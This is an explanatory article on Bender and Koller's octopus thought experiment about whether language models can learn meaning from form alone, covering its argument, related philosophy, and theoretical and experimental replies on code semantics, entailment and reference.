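# Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment and the replies to it

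## What does the octopus thought experiment say, and what is it meant to show?

The octopus test is a thought experiment about whether a machine can learn what language means by reading text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller presented it in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) in 2020. In their story, a clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways and learns to imitate one of them, but it has nothing useful to offer when the other is in danger. Bender and Koller used the story to argue that a system trained only on the outward form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

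Bender and Koller had in mind the models BERT, which Google released in October 2018, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released the following year. Both learn by predicting text. BERT broke records on many standard tests of language processing, and researchers began writing that such models "understand" sentences or "recall" facts. Bender and Koller considered these words, taken at face value, gross overclaims. Some experiments supported their view. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had found in 2019 that BERT's surprisingly good score on a test of argument reasoning fell to chance once the test included negated versions of its items, which made the words BERT had relied on useless as clues. Tom McCoy and colleagues had found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by the overlap between them, and did worse than chance where the overlap was misleading. But those results covered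 only one model and two tests, and Bender and Koller wanted an argument in principle.

The dispute had started on Twitter in 2018, in a long exchange sometimes known as the Semantics Megathread. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she kept having the same argument with people who insisted that the models really do understand, and that Koller proposed writing a peer-reviewed paper to end it. The argument continued after they presented the paper in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The meeting's theme that year was taking stock of the field, and ACL (2020) named the paper Best Theme Paper.

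### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. They use "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language. They describe this relation at two levels.

The level that matters most to them is communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance: to inform someone, to get something done, or just to be sociable. Write E for the set of expressions and I for the set of intents. Then

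M ⊆ E × I

is the set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. The other level is conventional meaning, also called standing meaning, which is whatever an expression contributes in every context of use. With S for the set of conventional meanings, a language such as English supplies a relation

C ⊆ E × S

that pairs each expression with its conventional meaning or meanings. To understand, on this account, is to recover i from e.

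A guest sitting by an open window might tell her host, "It's cold in here." Those words are the expression e. In English, C pairs e with a conventional meaning s, roughly that the temperature is low at the place and time of speaking. A wine merchant showing off his cellar could utter the same e with the same s, but with a different intent i. The guest wants the window shut, while the merchant wants to sell wine, and M contains both expression-intent pairs. The host gets from e to s because he knows English, and from s to i because he can see the window and has some idea of what guests want. An expression alone doesn't determine the intent, which is presumably why the slides for the conference talk, reused in the University of Washington's *Neural language models* lecture, define understanding as recovering i from e "in a context".

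Bender had already drawn the distinction in a workshop talk, *How to make ends meet* (Bender, 2018). She complained that systems that match typical phrasings to the needs of one task confuse what a sentence means with what a speaker means by it.

Conventional meanings must have an interpretation, such as a way to check a sentence for truth against a model of the world, so C, like M, links expressions to something outside language. Even a very deep grammatical analysis would therefore not count as meaning. What lies outside language need not be physical, and Bender and Koller mention bank accounts, computer file systems and worlds that exist only in the speaker's head.

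Bender and Koller also define a language model more narrowly than most people now do, as any system trained only to predict strings of characters, words or sentences.

### The island story

A and B, both fluent in English, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other using telegraphs and an undersea cable left by earlier visitors. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, cannot visit or see the islands, but he finds the cable and listens in. He knows no English at first, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he predicts B's replies to A with great accuracy. He notices which words appear in similar contexts and perhaps treats them as more or less interchangeable. But if he were shown several physical objects, he could not pick out the one a word refers to, because he has never come across those objects.

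Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A's messages, pretending to be B. This is a weak form of the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its written conversation from a human's. It is weak because A has no reason to suspect that B has been replaced.

At first they make small talk. The sample exchange in the slides is about a pretty sunset and lava lamps. Bender and Koller think O could manage this because small talk is mainly social and a reply only has to fit what came before. So fluent chat is poor evidence that the other party understands.

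Next A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed building instructions and asks for his experiences and suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so he could not build the catapult even if he had the means to build things underwater. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied. According to Bender and Koller, this is because A supplies all the meaning herself. She assumes that whoever writes English sentences has intents, so she gives O's words their conventional English meaning. She also assumes that she is talking to B, and uses what she knows about him to guess what he wants to convey. Nobody had the intent she infers, since O only sent a string of words. People did much the same with ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s to which some users became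 attached even though they knew it was a program.

Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. A stock phrase won't answer her question, so O would give himself away. (In an appendix, Bender and Koller put similar pleas to GPT-2 and got no helpful replies.) The scene is supposed to show a task that requires an accurate mapping from words to things. But Bender and Koller grant that the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking, and many fluent English speakers would have no idea how to fight a bear with sticks. O's failure would therefore not tell us which ability he lacked. That is one reason they added two narrower cases, one with a model trained only on Java code and one with a model trained on English text and photographs unconnected to it.

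### The argument and its two claims

Without the octopus, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, either intents (M) or conventional meanings that have an interpretation (C).
2. A system trained only to predict strings receives expressions, and nothing from the other side of either relation.
3. To learn such a relation, a learner needs some way to form guesses about what speakers intend and to test those guesses.
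4. Expressions alone do not provide one, in any quantity.
5. So a system trained only on form learns neither M nor C.

The first two premises are close to stipulations, since they follow almost directly from the definition of meaning, which one can dispute, and the narrow definition of a language model. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Bender and Koller word in two ways. In one passage they write that form does not give *sufficient* signal to learn M or C. In another they write that English sentences contain no information at all about what the speaker might be referring to, if the learner has no grasp of C and no sign of anyone's intent. The milder wording allows text to hold a lot of indirect evidence about meaning, just not enough of it, while the stronger wording rules this out. Their conclusion that models like BERT learn "some reflection of meaning" fits the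 milder wording better.

The argument above is about learning, and concludes that a learner of form alone acquires no meaning. Bender and Koller also claim that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", which is a claim about behaviour. Many readers have taken the whole thought experiment as this second claim, a prediction that the octopus will get caught. Either claim could be true without the other. If O mimicked flawlessly but had learned no meaning, the claim about learning would still hold, but the claim about behaviour would be false. If he failed the bear scene only because he reasons badly, he would be caught, but whether he had learned meaning would still be an open question.

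Bender and Koller defend the behavioural claim by arguing that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This is the weaker of their two arguments. A pocket calculator can correctly answer far more sums than anyone could store in it, because it follows a procedure, and in the story O already generalises across patterns. The point about memory does not show that no procedure learned from form could keep up with new intents, which is what Bender and Koller would need to show.

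The best record of what Bender and Koller said at the conference about the thought experiment's purpose is probably *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael 2020), an essay by Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington. It quotes from the conference's online chat, which has since disappeared. Michael later described the essay to Quanta Magazine as a takedown, though Bender had read a draft and corrected some misunderstandings. Michael reads the island scenes as illustrations of the main thesis, which nobody should infer from O's failure, and thinks that asking whether B had ever heard of bears misses the point. Bender wrote in the chat that the purpose was "to show what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input", and that it did not really matter under what circumstances O could fool A.

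Koller emphasised behaviour more. When Monojit Choudhury, another participant, summarised the thesis as the claim that some test will always distinguish a form-based system from one that grasps meaning, Koller agreed and added that unrestricted communication would eventually expose the form-only learner. So readers are not solely to blame for the confusion. The conference slides also combine the two claims: O failed to communicate because he had not learned meaning. By contrast, Bender (2025) leaves out the bear in her slides and summarises the experiment as an intelligent learner who has access only to form and learns only patterns in form.

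Which claim is at stake affects what could count as evidence against it. As Michael points out, the behavioural claim asserts only that *some* test exists which the system will fail, so no number of passed tests can refute it. The claim also has to be restricted to tests conducted in text, since a text-only model trivially fails any test with pictures because it cannot take them in. Bender and Koller discuss one result that might count against the claim about learning. Researchers had built translation systems from separate texts in two languages, with no paired translations. Bender and Koller write that if such systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but one could also infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. Since that inference is available, it is hard to see what a system could do in text that would force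 them to give up the claim.

### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The story resembles an older one in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules to produce answers that, he stipulates, nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand the Chinese, and he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

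Searle thus grants the perfect performance that Bender and Koller say a form-only learner would never reach. His argument applies to any program, whatever its origin, and the rules in his example come from programmers, who could know Chinese. Bender and Koller are concerned with how the system is built, and they observe that in the new models the training process, too, has access only to form. They accept that a program could understand, provided it learned from the right data. Searle thinks better data would make no difference, because the machine would still be manipulating symbols.

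Bender and Koller owe more to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed what he called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him asking how the interpretation of symbols can be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads to more words that need defining. Bender and Koller adopt this argument and conclude that modern hardware and vast amounts of text don't change it.

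Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. He thought the problem could be solved, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes, and proposed a hybrid of symbolic programs and neural networks. Not every word needs its own tie to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress of definitions stops once a reader knows enough of the defining words by some other route, most likely by being able to pick out what they refer to. Bender and Koller demand less than Harnad in one way, since he wanted the basic symbols tied to the senses and they would accept a file system. They demand more in another way, because their listener has to work out what a speaker intends, while a word in Harnad's scheme has to connect with a kind of thing.

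### How children learn

Bender and Koller deny that children learn language just by listening, a claim often made in reply to argue that a machine could do the same. Patricia Kuhl, a researcher on infant speech, had exposed nine-month-old English-learning babies to Mandarin in twelve sessions over a month, as she recalls in *Language and the Social Brain*. Those who spent the sessions with a live speaker learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart. Those who watched the same material on DVD or only heard it learned nothing, although the DVD viewers seemed riveted. Kuhl (2007) later proposed, in *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?*, that the earliest phase of language learning requires social interaction.

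Bender and Koller also cite Dare Baldwin's work on joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In that work, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a label for an object from someone who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

Baldwin's result bears more directly on the argument than Kuhl's. Telling Mandarin sounds apart is a matter of form, in Bender and Koller's own terms, so Kuhl found that babies need company even to learn form. This evidence refutes the reply about children, since they turn out not to learn from form alone. But language models learn form very well without company, which makes children a doubtful guide to what other learners can do. Bender and Koller therefore go further than the evidence allows when they write that, because children don't learn meaning from form, we should not expect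 machines to.

### What the argument exempts

The thesis covers only training on form, and Bender and Koller list many cases it doesn't cover. If the data pair text with photographs or other perceptual input, a system could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. The same is true of records of interaction, such as dialogues marked for whether the listener understood, or those that include signals like eye gaze. They call this an exciting avenue of research.

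Bender and Koller also exempt data in which people have labelled how two pieces of text relate. A reading-comprehension set, or a set of sentence pairs marked "entailed", contains more than form, and a sufficiently sophisticated network might learn some aspects of meaning from it, even if the network began as a pure language model and got the labelled data later. They are less sure about cues like "tl;dr", which can prompt a model to summarise a text. The model may only have learned to find instances of a relation without understanding the text, or declaring that the cue stands for a summary may already add a signal beyond form. They leave this question to the reader's perspective. They make a similar concession about their Java example, because programmers' code often includes tests that state what a program should return.

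## Can the meaning of code be learned from code alone?

Code is a cleaner case than the octopus story because anyone can find out what a program does by running it. Bender and Koller imagine a language model trained only on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The model gets no compiler (the software that translates Java into instructions a machine can run), none of the translated instructions, and no sample inputs or outputs for any particular program. It can have any design and train for any length of time. It must then execute a given program and return the correct output. Bender and Koller think this is plainly impossible, since the text of a Java program doesn't include information on how to run it.

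### The dispute over unit tests

But a lot of the code on GitHub does contain outputs. Programmers write unit tests, which check whether a piece of code works. A typical test contains an assertion such as `assertEquals(add(2, 3), 5)`, which states that two expressions have the same value. Bender and Koller heard this objection before they published, and they accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such pairs. They added that the learner's developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret unit tests, which would give it partial grounding as well as form.

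Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* disputes the condition. A model that has read a file as far as "assertEquals(f(x)," has its ordinary job of predicting the text that comes next, which is usually the value of f at x. To predict well in such places it has to evaluate f, and no developer needs to tell it that tests are special. Michael also points to weaker clues in code without tests. When programmers look up an item in an array, the index is nearly always within the array's bounds, and a model might work out some integer arithmetic from regularities like that.

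Michael's reply seems right about the developer, at least if noticing a recurring word counts as ordinary learning. He is less confident that tests are reliable evidence. Programmers choose which cases to test, and if their choices follow a pattern, a learner may be unable to separate that pattern from what Java does. Someone who can run programs can try the untested cases.

### Assertions in theory

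Even a learner that makes perfect use of assertions might not find enough in them. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this worry into a mathematical question. They gave the learner far more than any collection of code could provide, namely an assertion oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers any question about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, where the context is the text to the left and right. Write v(e | c) for the value of expression e in context c. Then the oracle is

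A(e, e′ | c) = 1 if v(e | c) = v(e′ | c), and 0 otherwise.

In a language of sums, for example, the oracle returns 1 for "4" and "2+2".

The learner has two parts. The first part, μ, can question the oracle, but it has to finish after finitely many questions. It turns each expression into a representation, which can be a number or any other piece of data. The second part, δ, has no access to the oracle. It gets two representations and a context, and decides whether the two expressions have the same value there. Merrill and colleagues say that the learner emulates a class of languages if δ is always right, that is, if

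v(e | c) = v(e′ | c) exactly when δ answers yes to μ(e), μ(e′) and c,

for every language in the class, every context, and every two expressions that can occur in that context. Roughly, μ stands for a language model after training, and δ for a procedure that reads the model's representations.

Emulation requires less than learning meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. A learner could sort expressions into groups of equal value without connecting any group to something outside the language. This matters less for the Java example, because the output Bender and Koller ask for is itself text.

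Whether emulation is possible depends on the language. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. A language of sums is strongly transparent because "2+6" is always 8, but Python isn't, because x can be 2 in one function and 5 in another.

Their first theorem is that a learner can emulate all strongly transparent languages. The proof gives a procedure for representing any expression. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shorter ones first, and asks the oracle whether each has the same value as the expression. It returns the position of the first match. The search stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "1+3", and at "5" for "2+3", so δ only needs to check whether two positions are the same. The search always ends, because it will eventually reach the expression itself. And since the language is strongly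 transparent, expressions that are equal on their own are equal in every context. The procedure is impractically slow for long expressions, but it proves that statements of equality can be enough for emulation.

### The secret bound

The second theorem is about a family of tiny languages based on Python. Each program defines a function, leq(), which returns whether n < M, and then prints either leq() or True. The number n appears in the program and varies between programs. M, which can be any whole number or infinity, is the same throughout a language, but its value doesn't appear in any program. The learner knows that the language belongs to this family, but not which one it is.

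Suppose the bound M is infinite. The learner queries whether leq() and True have the same value when n is 3, 10 and 50, gets a yes each time, and then has to stop and settle on its representations. If the bound had been 51, it would have received the same answers and settled on the same representations.

| n | leq() if the bound is 51 | leq() if the bound is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | True |
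| 10 | True | True |
| 50 | True | True |
| 60 | False | True |

Now someone asks about n = 60. δ receives the same representations and the same context in both languages, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help the learner, because a bound just above the largest n it tries will fit all the answers it has received. No learner can therefore emulate the whole family.

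Merrill and colleagues take this to strengthen Bender and Koller's claim that assertions need not provide enough signal. But the theorem depends on unusual conditions. In ordinary Python, a name without a value causes an error, so a programmer would have to write "M = 51" somewhere, and the learner could read it. The secret bound is more like a constant built into the language that no text mentions. Also, δ is not allowed to consult the oracle. If it were, one question about n = 60 would settle the matter.

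The learner must also succeed in infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues note that once n has a maximum, binary search finds the bound quickly. If no program uses an n above a million, the learner tries 500,000 first, then 750,000 or 250,000 depending on the answer, and after about twenty questions it knows the bound or knows that the bound is too high to matter. Their definition also allows no mistakes, so a learner that went wrong for one n in a billion would fail. They acknowledge that one might credit a speaker with understanding despite occasional errors, and they leave a more tolerant definition to future work. They sketch a similar puzzle in English ("There is a number. *n* is less than it") and suspect that natural language is harder to emulate than code, but they say they prove nothing about natural languages.

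It seems that a learner that had watched programs run would do no better, though this is an inference from the proof and not one of its stated conclusions. Someone who saw the programs for n = 3, 10 and 50 each print True couldn't rule out a bound of 51 either. Yet program outputs are what Bender and Koller say the Java model lacks. The obstacle, with or without grounding, is that finitely many observations don't determine a rule for infinitely many cases.

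*Ungrounded Meaning*, a blog post from April 2021, came close to this objection. It discusses an earlier version of the proof, which relied on the halting problem (no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop), and asks whether humans would fail too. Merrill and colleagues later changed their definition. A learner that knows the bound now succeeds, whereas before, even perfect knowledge of a language was sometimes not enough. But the learner couldn't discover the bound by watching programs run. Somebody would have to provide it, and could do so in text. The theorem therefore gives little support to the view that grounding is what the learner lacks.

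### Networks trained on assertions

The first theorem assumes unlimited questions and unlimited time, so it doesn't show that a real network would learn anything from assertions. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested this with a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They trained two networks of about 87 million parameters each, one designed like GPT-2 and the other like RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that learns to fill in hidden words. The training text was 819 million lines of the form a = b, where a and b were formulas with the same value. Neither T nor F ever stood alone on one side, so no line directly stated that a formula was true.

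Wu and colleagues then froze the networks and trained a probe, a small classifier, to judge from the networks' internal representations whether two new formulas had the same value. In a second version, the probe could give different positions in the formula different weights. They also tested the networks without a probe, by checking whether the networks gave T or F the higher probability in a slot where only one of them made the two sides equal.

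Next they made the language non-transparent. The formulas looked the same, but "not T" now changed every T in the expression beside it to F, and "not F" changed every F to T. For example, "(not T) or (T and T)" is true under the usual rules but false under the altered ones. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Test (accuracy, %) | GPT-2 type, transparent | GPT-2 type, altered | RoBERTa type, transparent | RoBERTa type, altered |
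|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe with weighting | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| Direct test | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

The transparent results are a good answer to Bender and Koller's remark that simple arithmetic is probably beyond any pure language model. Evaluating a formula is much the same kind of task, and these networks learned it from form. But they needed very convenient data, including assertions that something equals itself, which programmers have little reason to write. When the training text contained only independently chosen lines a = b, the simple probe scored 50.5% on the GPT-2-type network. Adding lines such as a = a raised this to 92.7%, and adding the reversed line b = a as well raised it to 98.8%.

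The altered language is harder to interpret because it depends on context, but its formulas also take more steps to evaluate, and the experiment can't fully separate these two effects. The GPT-2-type network still did much better than chance on the altered language. Wu and colleagues suggest that some property other than strong transparency may better predict what a model can learn.

They also tested the actual GPT-2 and BERT on English sentences, some of which can change from true to false when the same thing is described differently. Someone may want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she doesn't know they are the same man. But anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos. A probe could separate the two kinds perfectly in short sentences, though it only needed to spot verbs like "wants". When each sentence contained one verb of each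 kind, accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT. Both models predate the octopus paper, so this is weak evidence about later models.

### Entailment in ordinary text

English prose has no equivalent of assertEquals, but speakers' choices might carry similar information. A person who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the first sentence entails the second, meaning that whenever the first is true, so is the second. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that one can in principle recover entailment from such patterns.

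In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with x and then y. Then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). After saying x, such a speaker can always truthfully repeat it. If x entails y, the speaker can also always truthfully say y, so y is just as likely as a second x. If x is true and y false in even one situation, y is less likely.

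Real speakers also try to be informative and brief. For speakers who weigh these two aims, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed, the condition becomes

p(xy) / p(x END) = p(yy) / p(y END),

where END means that the speaker stops. If the two sides are equal, y tells the listener as little after x as it would after y itself. A later erratum adds that the test can also give a false positive when y nearly contradicts x.

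This holds for an ideal model that knows every probability exactly. Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences would take about 10^10 sentences for entailments between four-word sentences, roughly the number GPT-3 was trained on, and about 10^17 for ten-word sentences. In a toy language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world, a very simple model separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance. But Merrill and his co-authors doubted that neural models would do this in English, because the formula uses the probability that someone says the same sentence twice, and such repetition is very rare in the texts models are trained on.

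Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The scores predicted entailment well above chance, and more so in better models. On the theory, entailed sentences should be less likely to come next, but they were mostly more likely. Only some constructions, such as those with "and" and "or", fitted the theory. The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's speakers would. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas speakers who avoid redundancy should produce at most a few such sentences in every 100,000. Many of the entailed sentences repeated a point for emphasis, and others summed up or drew a conclusion.

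The result counts against the stronger version of Bender and Koller's claim, that text contains no information at all about meaning. It is less of a problem for the milder version, because entailment relates sentences to each other rather than to the world, and because the researchers needed human labels to determine the direction of the test.

### Predicting what programs do

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) is the most direct reply to the Java example. Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. They trained a network only to predict the next piece of text in a collection of 500,000 random programs, each preceded by five examples of the grid before and after the program ran. Given new examples, the network wrote a program that produced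 the right grids 92.4% of the time.

The training text never showed the grid halfway through a program. Even so, Jin and Rinard were able to train probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the network's internal states, and the best probe scored 82.3%. But the network might have merely stored a list of commands, which the probe then learned to interpret. To test this, they gave the commands different meanings and trained new probes to find the states that would have resulted. If the network had stored only a list, the new probes should have done as well as the originals. Exchanging left and right lowered the score only slightly, to 80.6%, but the mirrored path is easy to work out from the real one. With more thoroughly scrambled meanings, the score fell to 76.1%, and a simpler probe's score fell from 79.1% to 66.7%. The differences are modest,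 but they suggest that the network represented some of what the commands do.

This is good evidence against the condition that a developer must equip the learner to interpret tests, because nobody told the network what the examples were for. But since every program came with outputs, the experiment can't show what a model would learn from code without outputs. The programs were also very simple, with no loops or branches.

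Much larger models can now predict the output of programs, as Bender and Koller asked of theirs. *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation of coding models, reports that GPT-5 predicted the outputs of its Java programs perfectly. *Playing Psychic* (2026) uses an unfinished line of the form "assert f(input) ==" as its prompt, much as Michael had suggested. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that a model designed to simulate execution scored 85.0% on CRUXEval, a standard test with short Python functions. Text strings made up 73% of its wrong answers but only 46% of the correct outputs. None of these results meets the original condition of learning from code alone, because developers train such models on much more than bare code. A fair test would require removing every unit test, sample result and explanation from the training text, to see whether clues like Michael's array bounds are enough.

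A correct output also doesn't guarantee that the model followed the program. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that eight leading models sometimes gave the right final answer but got intermediate steps wrong, and that their accuracy varied between programs that do the same thing. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that changing the inputs, or rewriting the programs without altering their meaning, lowered most models' scores a little and GPT-5.2's substantially. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) also found gaps across 400 cases, but cautions against treating them as proof of any particular internal failure.

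Some researchers have changed the rules of the language. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), models received a formal description of a small programming language and had to predict the final values of a program's variables. One version of Qwen2.5, reasoning step by step, got 89% of them right on average in programs written by people. When the description swapped the meanings of familiar keywords, the model got 39%. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) found a similar drop when models had to predict whether a program would run or break a rule. These drops don't show that the models only repeat patterns. With unfamiliar symbols in place of the keywords, the same Qwen model still got 78%, so it could apply new rules fairly well when no old ones interfered. And a model can only misapply a keyword's usual meaning if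 it has learned that meaning.

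## Is understanding one thing, and does it need contact with objects?

Bender and Koller treat understanding as a single achievement, recovering a speaker's intent from an expression. Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson disagree in *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), whose title is their name for the mistake of treating language, meaning or understanding as one uniform thing. People do many different things with language, from naming objects to negotiating, and nobody is good at all of them. Sahlgren and Carlsson would therefore rather ask to what extent, and in which way, a model understands.

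### Kinds of understanding

They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Structural understanding lets someone produce coherent language, referential understanding lets someone identify the things and situations that words describe, and social understanding is the ability to interpret other people's intentions. Their preprint adds a possible fourth kind, performative understanding, which is the ability to carry out, or at least attempt, the action mentioned.

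The preprint also has the best illustration. Someone carrying a heavy load walks up to a door and calls out "door!" to a bystander. If the bystander points and answers "yes, it is", he has used the word correctly and knows what it refers to, but he has missed what the speaker wants. If he takes the load instead of opening the door, he has misread the request but still met the need. The published version only mentions the example in passing. In the preprint, Sahlgren and Carlsson call Bender and Koller's definition of understanding a clear case of the fallacy, but in the published version they praise its clarity and observe that it mainly covers the social kind of understanding.

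The two versions also reply differently to the octopus thought experiment. The preprint supposes that O has also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read all the text passing through it for some 20 years. O might well then say something useful about fighting a bear with sticks, although he still couldn't recognise a bear. The published version leaves out the internet cable and attributes O's failure to a lack of expertise that people can share. Sahlgren and Carlsson put the bear question to their colleagues, whose replies included "Drinking on the job again are we?" Both versions' replies count against the claim that O would get caught, but not much against the claim about learning, which is meant to hold for any amount of text.

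### Intents, dualism and the intentional stance

Sahlgren and Carlsson also object that intents are too vague for the formula M ⊆ E × I. It isn't clear whether an intent belongs to a word, a sentence or a whole turn, which in writing may be as long as a novel. Speakers can disagree with their audience about what they meant. And the formula seems to have the odd consequence that a scripted restaurant-booking chatbot understands language more fully than a model with near-human scores in reading comprehension, because the chatbot sorts customers' replies into a few preset intents.

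The vagueness makes M hard to measure, but it doesn't give a text-only learner any better access to M. The chatbot isn't much of a problem for Bender and Koller either. Its designers linked expressions to a handful of intents, and Bender and Koller could say that it understands those few and nothing else.

The charge of dualism is even weaker. Sahlgren and Carlsson worry that Bender and Koller's talk of worlds in the speaker's mind puts meanings in front of an inner observer, who then turns them into words, a picture the philosopher Daniel Dennett mocked as the Cartesian theatre. But Bender and Koller's theory allows words to get their meaning from a computer's file system, so it doesn't require an immaterial mind.

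A better argument in the same part of the paper is that intentions must leave traces in what people say, or nobody could communicate, and a model can learn from those traces. This is right, and it counts against the stronger wording of Bender and Koller's claim, but the same trace can fit several intentions. Human readers choose among them partly by knowing what people tend to want, and the dispute is about whether a learner could get that knowledge from text alone.

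Sahlgren and Carlsson would mostly prefer to stop asking whether a system "really" understands. They rely on Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Nobody needs to do this with a piece of wood, but people sometimes do it with a chainsaw ("it doesn't want to start!") and can hardly avoid it with animals and each other. On this view, "understanding" is a word for the complexity of a system's behaviour, and people will apply it to machines once simpler explanations become too cumbersome.

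In their preprint, Sahlgren and Carlsson imagine a robot doorman who hears "door!", sees the boxes in the speaker's arms and opens the door. They say it would be strange to insist that he hadn't understood. Bender and Koller don't have to deny that he understood, because he has learned from images and examples of intents as well as text, and their argument exempts such data.

Bender and Koller also have a more general reply. In their paper, they anticipated the objection that "meaning" doesn't mean what they say it means, and answered that theirs was a working definition, as general as they could make it while still linking language to something outside language. They can therefore accept the division between kinds of understanding and restate their thesis to say that learning from form alone may give structural understanding, but not the referential or social kind. Sahlgren and Carlsson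 already agree with part of this, writing in their preprint that no language model, whatever its size, will by itself understand instructions in the sense of carrying them out.

Two disagreements remain. One is the factual question of whether a learner can pick up speakers' intentions from text. The other is whether structural knowledge should be called "understanding" at all. That is largely a question about words, but part of Bender and Koller's original complaint was also about words.

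### Meaning without reference

Sahlgren and Carlsson exclude recognizing objects from what a text-only model can do. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question how much that exclusion matters. They take the octopus story to assume that reference determines meaning, and they give counterexamples. Nobody can point to an object called "justice", and aphid-sized accordions don't exist, but both expressions mean something. Postage stamps could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. People would accept all these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered.

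Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, that is, in how the concept relates to others such as payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, few people can say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can still make sense of F = ma. On this view, reference is an optional part of a concept's role. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, just as people once didn't know that water was H₂O, but both already had some of the meaning. Piantadosi and Hill point out that human concepts produced the text a model learns from, so the model might infer those concepts from the text, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement.

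These examples show that a word can be meaningful without a referent of its own, but not that a whole vocabulary can. A reader can imagine the tiny accordion because she knows about aphids and accordions, and if she knows those only through other words, Harnad's dictionary problem applies again. Bender and Koller also never equated meaning with reference to objects. Still, Piantadosi and Hill have a good case against dismissing O's knowledge. If he knows that people pay for stamps and put them on letters, he knows much of what an English speaker knows about stamps.

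### Referring to things one has never met

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words might refer to objects the model has had no contact with. In their main example, Luke has heard of the mathematician Peano from just one sentence, which wrongly says that Peano, rather than Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke repeats the claim in a text message. He has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything about anyone.

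According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They are applying externalism, which they take from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this view, a word's reference depends more on its history and on other speakers than on what its user knows. In Putnam's example, someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms when he says "elm", because he defers to people who can.

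A model trained on Luke's sentence receives the name "Peano" with the same history. Lack of contact with Peano therefore doesn't in itself prevent the model from referring to him. That depends on whether the model counts as a member of the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking use of language is evidence of membership, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

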